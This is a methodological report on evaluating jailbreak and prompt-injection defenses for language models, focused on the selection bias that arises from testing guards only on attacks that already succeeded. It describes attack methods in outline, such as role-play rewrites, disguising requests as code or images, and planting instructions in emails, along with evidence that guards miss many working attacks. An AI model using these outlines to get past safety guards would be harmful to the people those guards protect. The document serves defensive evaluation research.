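# Testing jailbreak defenses only on successful attacks: the selection biases and how to avoid them

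## How jailbreak defenses are tested and where attacks are filtered out

Developers train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. It may be a role-play, a harmful question spread over several innocent-looking messages, a translation into a language that safety training barely covered, or a string of odd characters found by an optimization program. Developers respond with defenses, and researchers measure how well these work by attacking them.

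Some of these measurements use only attacks that have already worked. A researcher collects jailbreak attempts, has an automated grader mark the successful ones, and tests the defense only on those. This saves money and keeps ineffective attacks out of the test, but it also changes what the measured percentage means. The change is easy to miss because papers use the same names ("detection rate", "attack success rate") for numbers computed on quite different sets of attacks.

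*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts defenses by where they act. Some screen the input before the model reads it. Some add safety instructions to the system prompt, the text an operator places before every conversation. Others retrain the model, intervene while it generates its answer, or screen the finished answer. Input and output screens are the easiest to reason about because many of them either block a message or pass it on unchanged. We call such a defense a gate and write B for the event that it blocks. A gate's block rate is the share of attempts in a stated set that it blocks.

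### One request, start to finish

Suppose a tester picks a harmful request from a public collection such as HarmBench, and the request is for a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password. The tester uses an attack method to rewrite the request, say as dialogue for a novel about a con artist, and sends the rewritten prompt to the target model, the model the attack is meant to make comply. This is one attempt, meaning one adversarial prompt or conversation in pursuit of one harmful request, whether or not it works.

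After the target model responds, a grader, usually another language model, assigns the response a label J, which is 1 for a successful jailbreak and 0 otherwise. In Xu and colleagues' definition, the grader compares the response with the original request and isn't given the rewritten prompt, which may disguise the request too well for the comparison to work.

The tester repeats this over the whole collection, typically 100 to 500 requests according to Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, and reports an attack success rate (ASR). The ASR can be a share of attempts or a share of requests, and the two can differ widely. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, ran six automated attacks against a defense called DERTA. The best single attack succeeded on 35.0% of the requests, while at least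 one of the six succeeded on 68.3%. The grader matters at least as much. For attacks in low-resource languages, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured a mean ASR of 96.0% with keyword matching as the grader and 2.7% with a language model.

### What can happen to an attempt

Because graders make mistakes, this report uses separate symbols for the true outcomes. Undefended success, S0, is 1 if the attempt actually elicits harmful compliance without an added defense. Defended success, S1, is 1 if the same attempt actually elicits it with the defense in place. An attempt against a gate can end in four ways.

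| Without the defense | The gate | With the defense | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 = 1 | blocks (B) | S1 = 0 | The gate stopped a working attack |
| S0 = 1 | passes | S1 = 1 | A working attack got through |
| S0 = 0 | blocks (B) | S1 = 0 | The gate blocked an attack that would have failed anyway |
| S0 = 0 | passes | S1 = 0 | The attack failed on its own |

The table treats the target model's response as fixed, but the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The table also applies only to gates, because retraining changes the model's answers generally, and an attempt that failed on the original model may succeed on the retrained one.

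A filtered set is an evaluation set that keeps only the attempts with J = 1, usually from runs against an undefended model. With a perfect grader, it would contain exactly the attempts with S0 = 1. Real graders also count some failed attempts as successes. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) reclassified 22.1% to 51.0% of sampled "successes" on three of four benchmarks after checking whether the harmful instructions would work.

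B and S1 are also easy to confuse, but "a prompt that passes a filter still has to elicit something harmful" (*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, 2026). Deployers probably care most about the residual ASR, the share of all attempts that still succeed with the defense in place. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evasion attack success rate" and computes it by multiplying the ASR by the share of attacks that the detector misses. In one of the paper's tests, attacks optimized against a detector called HiddenDetect succeeded 81% of the time on Llama-2-7B, and the detector caught 4% of them, giving a residual ASR of 78%. This calculation is exact only if the 4% refers to attacks that worked, or if the detector catches working and failing attacks equally often.

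### Where attempts drop out

Between the first request and the final percentage, a researcher can discard material at five points:

- Before any attack, by keeping only the requests that the plain model refuses. This removes whole requests, however an attack on them would have gone.
- During the attack, by stopping the search at the first response that the grader marks as a success. Here the missing attempts never take place at all.
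- After the attack, by archiving only the successes. The failures did happen, but later researchers cannot look at them.
- When testing a defense, by running it only on such an archive, so that the defense never meets an attack that failed earlier.
- When checking the grader, by sending only its positives to human labelers, who can then catch its false alarms but none of the jailbreaks it missed.

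Xu and colleagues define a jailbreak as starting from a harmful prompt that the model would normally refuse. This restriction makes sense because a model that answers the plain request doesn't need to be jailbroken. But the line between refused and answered requests is not always clear. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each unchanged harmful request and measured an ASR of 50% with their language-model grader, without using any attack.

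Attacks that work by trial and error naturally stop early, because they query the target model only until the grader reports a jailbreak or the budget runs out. Beyer and colleagues call these "many-trial" attacks and contrast them with "single-trial" attacks, which optimize one prompt first and test only that. PAIR, a popular many-trial attack, may use up to 60 responses from the target model on a single request. The stopping rule often also determines which prompts are archived. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) describe the standard protocol as accepting a prompt into the attack dataset as soon as the grader returns one harmful verdict.

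Public competitions produce larger archives of successful attacks. Two recent examples concern prompt injection, which is closely related to jailbreaking. The attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a benchmark of 4,700 attacks on 44 target behaviors. It regraded the competition's submissions more strictly, sampled up to five attacks for each pair of behavior and model, and tested them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) uses a similar method, with up to nine successful attacks per pair and 2,679 in all. Some pairs had no successful attacks and so contributed none. The benchmark therefore has no attacks from a model on any behavior where it resisted every attempt, but often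 has the maximum number from a model that failed many times.

### The human jailbreak archive of 2024

An older dataset went through several of these filters. Li and colleagues tested whether defenses that withstood automated attacks would also withstand human attackers. They gave experienced red teamers (testers who play the attacker) a chat interface and 240 requests from HarmBench, and had them attack four defenses built on the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

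A first red teamer had 30 minutes per request and rated the result as failed, partially successful or fully successful. After a partial success, a second red teamer started from scratch. A reviewer then checked the full successes. If the reviewer rejected one, a third red teamer made a fresh attempt, and a second reviewer approved or discarded it. Finally, the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter the jailbreaks that the reviewers had approved. Between 88.4% and 94.3% passed, depending on the defense, and the team dropped the rest to keep its count conservative.

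The red teamers broke between 51.7% and 87.9% of the 240 requests, depending on the defense. The denominator includes the requests they failed to break, so these rates aren't filtered by success. But the archive the team published afterwards, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, contains only successful submissions, with 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations. The published rates imply that about 275 of the 960 pairings of a request with a defense ended without an accepted jailbreak, and the archive has no record of what the red teamers tried in those cases. The team also removed every model response for safety reasons, so later users can't regrade the conversations without running them again.

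The red teamers achieved these successes against defended models, so each entry records S1 = 1 for one particular defense from 2024, whereas most filtered sets record success against a model with no added defense. A new defense that stops 90% of the human jailbreaks has therefore stopped attacks that people shaped around the weaknesses of older defenses. Those attacks may be harder to stop than average, or merely different.

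For the automated attacks in the same study, the team reversed the order of checking, so GPT-4o graded the responses first and people then reviewed all 464 that it had marked as harmful. Reviewing only those responses would have been the last filter in the list above, but the team also gave the reviewers 100 random responses that GPT-4o had marked as harmless, and they found no missed jailbreaks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) uses a more balanced design to choose its grader. From each of ten experiments, people labeled 25 responses that automated graders had called jailbroken and 25 that they had not.

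### Defenses tested on past successes

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 show how researchers word the rule when they evaluate detectors.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested safety filters on attacks built from 417 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the grader. Their tables give detection rates over all samples, but one chart gives them only for "samples judged as attack-successful by Judge against Mistral-7B", a small open model. The chart therefore keeps nearly all attempts from the attack TAP, which had a success rate of 0.98 on Mistral-7B, but loses more than half of those from CodeChameleon, which had a rate of 0.42. The tables also count attacks that failed. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the filter Llama Guard flagged 88% of the prompts from the attack DeepInception, but the attack's success rate there was 0.00, so all or nearly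 all of the flagged prompts hadn't worked.

*LLMail-Inject* (2025) draws on a public challenge in which participants tried to hijack an LLM-based email assistant. Afterward, the organizers reran all the detection defenses on "submissions that successfully called the send_email tool", 25,323 from the first phase and 3,688 from the second. The best detector, itself a language model, caught 99.4% and 96.5% respectively. This set includes only successful attacks, but success was determined unusually reliably, because a program can check whether the assistant called the tool without anyone having to judge whether a text is harmful.

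*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defenses that inspect the input, excludes failed attacks from its detection rate by definition. The rate is "recall over realized jailbreaks", meaning the share of successful attacks that the monitor flags. The paper's attack success rate (ASR) is a share of all conversations. Both choices are legitimate and the paper states both, but subtracting one percentage from the other gives a meaningless result because their denominators differ.

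No survey has measured how common success-only testing is. Xu and colleagues compare which attack, defense and grader metrics 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys cover, but their table doesn't record whether anyone discarded failed attempts. This can be hard to tell from the papers themselves. Beyer and colleagues complain that researchers often test on a subset of a dataset and document the selection criteria poorly or not at all.

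### Selection bias and the two questions

Selection bias is the error of treating a sample as representative when an item's chance of entering it depends on the thing under study. For example, suppose a gym asks its members in December whether they kept up the exercise habit they began in January. Most will say yes, because most of the people who gave up have canceled their membership. The survey is fine as a description of current members, but the result is biased if the gym advertises it as the odds that a newcomer will keep exercising.

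A test set filtered to include only successful attacks lets a researcher measure what share of those attacks a defense stops. That is the right measurement for some purposes, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed against the defended system. If a defense blocks 90 of 100 archived successes, attacks may still succeed often or hardly ever, depending on what share of attempts work without the defense. The archive can't be used to calculate that share because it contains no failed attempts.

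A detector's measured block rate can change when the test includes failed attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) evaluated a monitor that caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output but 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts, both at a 1% false alarm rate on benign inputs. The monitor's designers did not build it to catch attacks that fail, so the lower figure is not a defect. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found no such gap in two production prompt-injection detectors, a result it could obtain only because it kept the failed attacks. Attacks that the detectors missed succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, and attacks that they caught succeeded 37% to 46% of the time, so the detectors were about as likely to stop an attack that would fail as one that would work.

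## What a block rate on successful attacks does and does not measure

This section assumes that the grader makes no mistakes and that an attempt ends the same way every time someone runs it. Neither is true of real graders and models, and later sections drop both assumptions. Under these assumptions, a filtered set contains exactly the attempts with S0 = 1, so any change in the block rate comes from the change of denominator. A working attempt is one with S0 = 1, and a failing attempt is one with S0 = 0.

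### Two formulas for a gate

A gate's block rate on all attempts is the average of its block rates on working and failing attempts, weighted by the size of each group:

P(B) = P(B | S0) × P(S0) + P(B | not S0) × P(not S0)

P(S0) is the undefended ASR, the share of all attempts that succeed without the gate. A filtered set measures P(B | S0), the share of those successful attempts that the gate blocks. It cannot measure P(B | not S0), the block rate on failing attempts, because it contains no failing attempts.

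To cause harm despite a gate, an attempt has to work without the defense and also get past the gate. So:

residual ASR = P(S0) × (1 − P(B | S0))

The block rate on failing attempts doesn't appear here. Whether the gate blocks all of them or none, the same number of attacks succeed.

The first formula also gives the distance between the filtered and the unfiltered block rate:

P(B | S0) − P(B) = P(not S0) × (P(B | S0) − P(B | not S0))

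Filtering therefore matters most when most attempts fail and the gate treats working and failing attempts very differently.

### Two guards on the same 1,000 attempts

Suppose a tester has 1,000 attempts, of which 100 work on the undefended model, and runs two guards on all of them.

| | Guard 1 | Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Working attempts blocked (of 100) | 40 | 95 |
| Failing attempts blocked (of 900) | 855 | 90 |
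| Block rate on all attempts | 89.5% | 18.5% |
| Block rate on the filtered set | 40% | 95% |
| Residual ASR | 6% | 0.5% |

Guard 1's block rate on all attempts is almost five times Guard 2's, but it lets through twelve times as many working attacks (60 versus 5). A guard could produce these results if it had learned to recognize little besides old, well-known jailbreak templates that the target model already refuses.

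The best argument for filtering is that it ranks guards correctly by residual attack success rate (ASR) when they face the same attempts. P(S0), the probability that an attempt succeeds without a guard, is then the same for each, so the guard with the higher filtered block rate always has the lower residual ASR. An unfiltered block rate also counts blocked attacks that would have failed anyway, so it can rank two guards in the wrong order.

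For a gate, the filtered block rate also equals the relative reduction in ASR. Guard 2 lowers the ASR from 10% to 0.5%, a 95% reduction. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* uses this relative reduction, averaged over several attacks, as its main measure of how well a defense works.

The filtered block rate alone doesn't give the residual ASR, which also depends on P(S0). P(S0) is easy to record, because whoever built the filtered set already had to run all 1,000 attempts on the undefended model to find the 100 that worked. If they report both totals, a reader can use any gate's filtered block rate to calculate its residual ASR on those 1,000 attempts.

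The equality holds for attempts but can fail badly for requests. CASCADE counts a request as broken if any try within a fixed query budget succeeds. One of its attacks, SequentialBreak, uses three templates to hide the harmful request among harmless ones. A single pass through the three templates broke 51.7% of requests on Vicuna-7B. When the classifier Llama Guard 3 screened the answers, this fell to 35.3%, a relative reduction of 32%. With the full budget of 36 queries per request, screening lowered the figure only from 100% to 97%, a relative reduction of 3%, because the attacker needs just one of the 36 to get through.

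### The same reversal in published tests

Real guards show the same pattern, though less clearly. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which presents a way to run guardrails on encrypted prompts, tested three existing guardrails against six families of attack. It reported how many attempts each guardrail let through and how many attacks succeeded. The table converts the pass rates into block rates and adds the relative reduction in ASR.

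| Guardrail | Attempts blocked | ASR | Reduction in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.0% | – |
| Llama Guard | 61.3% | 7.1% | 35% |
| GradSafe | 37.7% | 10.8% | 2% |
| JBShield | 23.0% | 11.0% | 0% |

GradSafe blocked well over a third of the attempts but prevented almost no successful attacks. The figures are averages over attack families, so the last column is only a rough guide to the block rate on working attempts, but the more detailed results support the same conclusion. GradSafe blocked 96% of the prompts from one attack, AutoDAN, but changed ASR by at most one percentage point in every family, so hardly any of the AutoDAN prompts it blocked can have been working ones.

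*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives a smaller example, testing two probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations) on 100 plain harmful requests to Vicuna-7B. One probe blocked 89% of the requests and the other 21%, but with either probe 3% of the requests succeeded, compared with 7% without a defense. Seven successes are too few to show that the probes are equally good, but the 68-point difference in block rate comes almost entirely from requests that Vicuna would not have answered harmfully anyway.

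### Who did the refusing

The attempts that fail in these tests do so largely because the target model refuses them. A guard placed in front of the model blocks many of these attempts first, though the model would have refused them anyway. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of a defended system's refusals come from the guard.

One way to separate the guard's refusals from the model's own uses the fixed sentence that the guard returns when it judges a prompt unsafe. The model never receives a blocked prompt, so the tester can count the blocks without a grader by counting the responses that match this sentence exactly. A looser match would also pick up some of the model's own refusals. A language-model judge then counts the refusals among the remaining responses, so no response is counted twice. The guard's share of all refusals is its blocks divided by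 the sum of the two counts. Anyone who has stored the responses from an old experiment can calculate this share without running the guard or the model again.

The main test used WildGuard, a text-only guard, in front of two models that also accept images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. The harmful requests came from HarmBench. The counts below are per 100 prompts.

| What the guard read | Guard's blocks | Model's own refusals | Guard's share |
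|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder (the request was in an image) | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised prompt, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In the first setting, the attacker writes the request in plain words but sends it as a picture. WildGuard can't read pictures, so it lets them all through. In the second, the attacker sends text but disguises the request, either by scattering its words through a Python program that the model has to complete or by rewriting it in formal logic.

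The third setting uses the same disguised attacks, but the tester gives the guard the original benchmark request to classify. A deployed guard never receives that request, because the attacker doesn't send it. With the guard in place, the ASR was 25% to 48% when the guard classified what the attacker sent, and 1% when it classified the original request.

Zhang and colleagues devised this analysis after collecting the first data. To guard against reading a pattern into those data, they registered their predictions and tested them on 20 more combinations of model, guard and attack, and the predictions held. An independent repeat of the disguised attacks gave nearly the same counts.

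### Why a share of refusals is not harm prevented

Zhang and colleagues point out that the guard's share is a fraction of the system's refusals and doesn't measure how many harmful answers the guard prevented. A share of 99% therefore doesn't show that the guard provides nearly all the safety, nor does 0% show that the guard is useless here but the system is fine. To measure how many harmful answers the guard prevented, a tester has to compare the ASR with and without the guard on the same prompts.

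They also ran that comparison. Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 of 100 undisguised text requests in front of either model, and it accounted for a similar share of the refusals, 84% with InternVL3 and 89% with Pixtral. Adding the guard reduced the ASR from 45% to 9% on Pixtral, but the ASR stayed at 5% on InternVL3 because that model already refused nearly everything the guard blocked.

A block rate of 0% can also accompany very different outcomes. The two text-only guards blocked nothing on either model when the requests arrived as images. InternVL3 refused 91 of the 100 requests on its own, and its ASR stayed between 7% and 9%. Pixtral answered most of them, and its ASR was about 60% with or without a text-only guard. GuardReasoner-VL, a guard that can read images, cut Pixtral's ASR to 2%.

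If each attempt has the same outcome when repeated, the block rate on working attempts equals the relative reduction in ASR. By these figures, Llama Guard 3 would have scored 80% on a filtered set from Pixtral and 0% on one from InternVL3. The InternVL3 set would contain only five attempts, too few for a reliable percentage. Even a large filtered set wouldn't show that few attacks succeeded on InternVL3 without the guard, because the filter removes the failed attempts, 95 in this case.

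WildGuard blocked 28% to 30% of all disguised attempts in each of the four pairings of model and disguise, but it reduced ASR by anywhere from 16% to 39%. Some of this range is noise. On one pairing, the reduction was 9 points in the first collection and 16 in the repeat.

Filtering for successful attacks does not prevent the mistake in the third setting. On InternVL3 with the Python disguise, the same working attacks give a block rate of 16% if the guard is given the prompt as sent and 98% if it is given the plain request. The mistake is easy to make when an archive stores both texts. Zhang and colleagues read the code of other projects and found that a widely used benchmark of image jailbreaks stores the two side by side without marking which is which. They found no published result in those projects that the mix-up had inflated, and the only case known so far is their own earlier measurements.

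### When filtering changes little

According to the distance formula above, the filtered and unfiltered block rates are close in two situations. The first is when nearly all attempts succeed. In Xin and colleagues' test, 98% of the TAP attacks succeeded on Mistral-7B, so dropping the failures could change a block rate by at most two percentage points. The second is when the gate blocks successful and failed attempts about equally often. The filtered set then behaves like a smaller random sample of all the attempts.

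The detectors in *Confidently Wrong* were in the second situation. The study used 210 prompt injections, each an instruction placed at the end of an email or a table. Sixty of them inserted scams or misinformation. The other 150 hijacked the model's behavior, for example by making it answer in emoji or another language. Three detectors scored each document, and separately, two live models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B) were asked to summarize it. The models had no other defense.

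Where possible, a program decided whether an injection had worked by looking for emoji, decodable text or the scam link in the output. A language model judged the rest. The study also ran the documents without injections, to correct for models producing such output anyway, but they almost never did. Overall, 41% of the injections worked on the larger model and 43% on the smaller.

The study reports how many working injections each detector let through, and how many injections it let through in total. The two block rates follow from these counts.

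| Detector | Target model | Block rate, all injections | Block rate, working injections | Working injections missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 36% | 64% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Qwen2.5-3B | 32% | 32% | 68% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 40% | 60% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Qwen2.5-3B | 44% | 47% | 53% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 3% | 97% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | Qwen2.5-3B | 5% | 2% | 98% |

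The two larger detectors missed 53% to 68% of the working injections, and the smallest missed nearly all of them. The two block rates are never more than about four points apart, so a tester who had kept only the working injections would have reached the same verdict on all three detectors.

The two rates agree because the injections that the larger detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on Qwen2.5-7B, 44% of the missed injections worked (95% confidence interval 36% to 54%), compared with 37% of the caught ones (27% to 46%). With intervals this wide, whether an injection is caught could be independent of whether it works, or there could be a moderate difference in either direction. The smallest detector caught only 11 injections, too few for the comparison to be of much use.

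Near-independence makes sense because the study found that these detectors respond mostly to the wording of a text. When a harmless-sounding instruction was hidden in a document, the three detectors gave average attack scores of 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether Qwen obeys the instruction depends on other things, which the detectors can't access.

The result may not hold for a different mix of attacks, though. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 caught 78% of the scam and misinformation injections but only 31% of the hijacks, and one kind of hijack, emoji substitution, worked every time on both models. A collection with many more emoji attacks would probably contain more working injections that this detector misses, and then filtering to successful attacks would lower its block rate.

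Some types of guard will probably break the independence. An output screen checks the model's answer, so it has nothing harmful to block when the model refuses, and its block rate on failed attempts will usually be low, like Guard 2's in the example above. An input screen trained on the same known attacks as the model will tend to behave like Guard 1. To find out which case applies, a tester has to run the guard on at least a sample of failed attempts.

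### Defenses that are not gates

So far, an attempt that failed without the defense has always failed with it too, which holds only for gates. If a defense rewrites the prompt, adds instructions to it or changes how the model generates its answer, the model may comply where it previously refused. The residual ASR needs a second term:

residual ASR = P(S0) × P(S1 | S0) + P(not S0) × P(S1 | not S0)

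For a gate, P(S1 | not S0) is zero, so the formula reduces to the earlier one. For other defenses, a set filtered to successful attacks can measure only the first term.

In the same example of 1,000 attempts, 100 succeed without a defense. A defense that rewrites prompts stops 50 of these, but 36 of the 900 attempts that used to fail now succeed. The residual ASR is therefore 86 in 1,000, or 8.6%. A tester who had only the 100 past successes would see half of them stopped and calculate a residual ASR of 5%. The defense actually reduces the ASR by 14% in relative terms, compared with 50% when measured on the filtered set.

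A small rate of new successes, here 4%, is enough to do this because failing attempts are so numerous. If the rate were just over 5.6%, or 51 of the 900, the model would be easier to attack with the defense than without it. For a model that resists nearly every attempt, an even lower rate is enough. If 10 of 1,000 attempts work at first and the defense stops 5 of them, then 5 new successes among the other 990 would cancel the benefit.

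The filtered set could not reveal such a harmful defense. Every attempt in it initially succeeded, so its ASR starts at 100% and cannot rise.

### Evidence that defenses create new successes

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* ran the same 800 adversarial prompts on Vicuna-7B with no defense and with each of seven defenses. Without a defense, 588 worked. Two of the defenses change what the model does. One, the refusal-priming prompt, is a system prompt meant to make the model more likely to refuse. The other, the perturbation aggregator, scrambles some characters in several copies of the prompt, runs the model on each copy and takes a majority vote. A third, the guard model, is an ordinary gate.

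The paper doesn't list how many prompts worked only with a defense present, but its success rates and correlations are enough to estimate the numbers.

| | Refusal-priming prompt | Perturbation aggregator | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past successes stopped (of 588) | 66 | 176 | 577 |
| Past failures that now work (of 212) | 48 | 44 | 0 |
| Reduction measured on past successes | 11% | 30% | 98% |
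| Actual reduction in ASR | 3% | 22% | 98% |

The guard model's filtered and actual reductions agree, as the gate formula predicts. Counting the new successes removes most of the refusal-priming prompt's apparent benefit.

Part of both counts of new successes must be noise. In the study, grading identical responses a second time changed 1% to 8% of the labels, depending on the defense, and 48 prompts are only 6% of 800. Random variation between runs of the model adds more noise. The percentages in the two middle columns are therefore rough, and the true number of new successes could be much lower.

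An optimization program had tuned 100 of the 800 prompts against the refusal-priming prompt itself. Of these, 79% worked with the priming prompt in place and 73% worked without it, so at least six worked only with it. This is unsurprising, since the program was searching for prompts that work with the defense in place, but it also suggests that an attacker who knows about a defense may find attacks that no test on the undefended model would select.

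*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* found cases where a defense raised the overall ASR. Defensive Prompt Patch, for example, appends optimized text to the user's prompt. Against ReNeLLM, an attack that uses a language model to rewrite requests, the patch raised the ASR from 59.8% to 68.3% on Vicuna and from 63.3% to 70.3% on GPT-3.5. These rates are shares of requests, averaged over repeated runs of the attack.

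The same experiment includes a check on noise. A perplexity filter only blocks prompts that look like gibberish, so it can't cause new successes. Yet the measured ASR of ReNeLLM rose with the filter in place, by 4.3 points on Vicuna and 4.5 on GPT-3.5. Chance can evidently produce rises of that size, which leaves only a few points of the patch's effect unexplained. Against another attack, DSN, the patch lowered the ASR on both models, by 8 and 22 points. The patch's effect seems to depend on how the attack works, which an average over attacks would hide.

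Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested a defense in which the target model first paraphrases the user's prompt. The attack success rate fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B (from 10 to 12 of 20 prompts). They suggest that paraphrasing may remove some of the wording that a model relies on to recognize a harmful request, but they did not test this explanation. They also warn against reading much into two extra successes, especially as their grader for this experiment was faulty. It looked for a fixed list of refusal phrases and counted some refusals as jailbreaks because they contained a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one.

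AI agents can react to added instructions in the same way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks* (2025) attacked agents with misleading notifications, then added a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to ignore any notification unrelated to its goal. The attack success rate fell for a few of the underlying models but rose for more of them.

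## Why attacks chosen for succeeding once fail more often the next time

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a harmful answer on one run and a refusal on the next. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. Even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely word, the output can vary. Monteuuis and colleagues sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0. Haiku's answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time, but Sonnet's only 58.5%.

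A fixed prompt therefore has a per-attempt success probability, p, which is the chance that it succeeds on one fresh run against a given model. A filtered set contains the prompts that succeeded on one particular run. Some of them have a high p, but others have a low p and succeeded by luck. Most of the lucky ones fail on the next run, so the success rate drops even though nobody has changed the model or added a defense. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it is also why the pupils with the best marks on one test tend to do a little worse on the next.

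### The success rate to expect on a rerun

Suppose a tester runs many prompts once on an undefended model and keeps those that succeed, and the grader makes no mistakes. Each prompt has probability p of entering the set. If the runs are independent, it has probability p × p, or p², of entering the set and also succeeding on a fresh run. Write E[ ] for the average over all the prompts, including the discarded ones. The tester keeps a share E[p] of them, and a share E[p²] succeeds both times, so:

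success rate of the kept prompts on a fresh run = E[p²] / E[p]

E[p²] is the square of the average plus the variance, which gives an equivalent formula:

success rate of the kept prompts on a fresh run = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p]

The kept prompts therefore succeed at least as often as the average prompt when retested, and how much more often depends on how much p varies. If every prompt had the same p, the filter would select only for luck, and the kept prompts would succeed no more often than the discarded ones. The kept prompts' success rate on the retest reaches 100% only if each prompt either always works or never does.

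Testers also use other rules for keeping prompts. If a rule keeps a prompt with probability w(p), the fresh success rate is E[w(p) × p] / E[w(p)]. A rule that keeps any prompt with at least one success in n runs has w(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^n. A rule that requires k successes in a row has w(p) = p^k.

### A defense that does nothing

Suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are reliable (each succeeds with probability 0.9) and 900 are unreliable (each succeeds with probability 0.1). On a single undefended run, about 90 of each kind succeed, and the tester keeps these 180. On a fresh run, about 81 of the reliable prompts and 9 of the unreliable ones succeed again, which is 50% of the 180.

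Suppose the tester makes that second run with a defense that has no effect. The tester sees successes fall from 180 to 90 and concludes that the defense halves attack success.

The size of this error depends on the rule for keeping prompts:

| Rule | Reliable prompts kept (of 100) | Unreliable prompts kept (of 900) | Success on a fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in a single run | 90 | 90 | 50% |
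| Any success in ten runs | 100 | 586 | 22% |
| Three successes in a row | 73 | 1 | 89% |

Running each prompt more times makes the problem worse, because more of the unreliable prompts succeed at least once. With enough runs, the tester would keep all 1,000 prompts, and the success rate on a new run would fall to 18%, the average for the full set.

Requiring three successes in a row nearly removes the drop, but it leaves a set of about 74 prompts, of which only about one is unreliable. In the full collection, unreliable prompts produce half of all successes on an ordinary run. A defense that blocked every reliable prompt and nothing else would therefore stop 99% of the attacks in the set but only half of the successes in the full collection.

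In the single-run case, about 90 of the 820 discarded prompts succeed on the next run, and the same number of kept prompts fail. The two numbers should match for any spread of p, because "success, then failure" and "failure, then success" both have probability p × (1 − p). A defense that really works makes more prompts stop working than start, so a tester who has kept the failures can check for that difference. Chance changes like these probably also explain some of the new successes on Vicuna with the refusal-priming prompt.

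### How large the drop is on real models

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) measured the drop directly. The attack makes small random changes to a request and keeps trying until the grader reports a success. The researchers took prompts that had worked and sent each one another 100 times, unchanged and with no added defense. At temperature 1, the prompts produced harmful answers on average 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. For text, the averages ranged from 15% on Gemini Pro to 46% on Claude Sonnet. Newer models may have different rates, but on these 2024 models, a tester who took 100% as the baseline would have credited a useless defense with stopping about 70% of the text attacks.

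The same study found that at temperature 0, most prompts either worked consistently or failed consistently. This fits the formula, since chance has little effect on the outcome when p is near 0 or 1.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench five times each and then, separately, 150 times each. The share of unsafe answers from Qwen 2.5 7B was 7.5% in both sets of runs, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554.

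These figures put an upper limit on how often the original 771 prompts succeed on a fresh run. A rate of 7.54% means about 429 unsafe answers per pass through the benchmark. If the 771 prompts had produced all of these, each would have succeeded 56% of the time on average. The true rate must be lower, because 790 other prompts produced some of the unsafe answers. For Gemma 3n E4B, the same calculation gives at most 43% for the 84 prompts that succeeded in the first five runs. The grader agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 sampled answers, so some of the newly found prompts may be grading errors.

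### One-shot and best-of-many success

The AIRBench figures also show why a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of tries. One-shot success is the share of single runs that succeed. Best-of-many success is the share of requests that succeed at least once in a given number of runs. If each run of a prompt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K runs is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

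*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) examines a comparison that gave one attack many more tries than the other. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that sampling Llama 2 13B Chat under many different decoding settings (the rules for choosing each next word) succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for the attack GCG. But the sampling attack got 392 responses per request and needed only one success, whereas GCG got a single response. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

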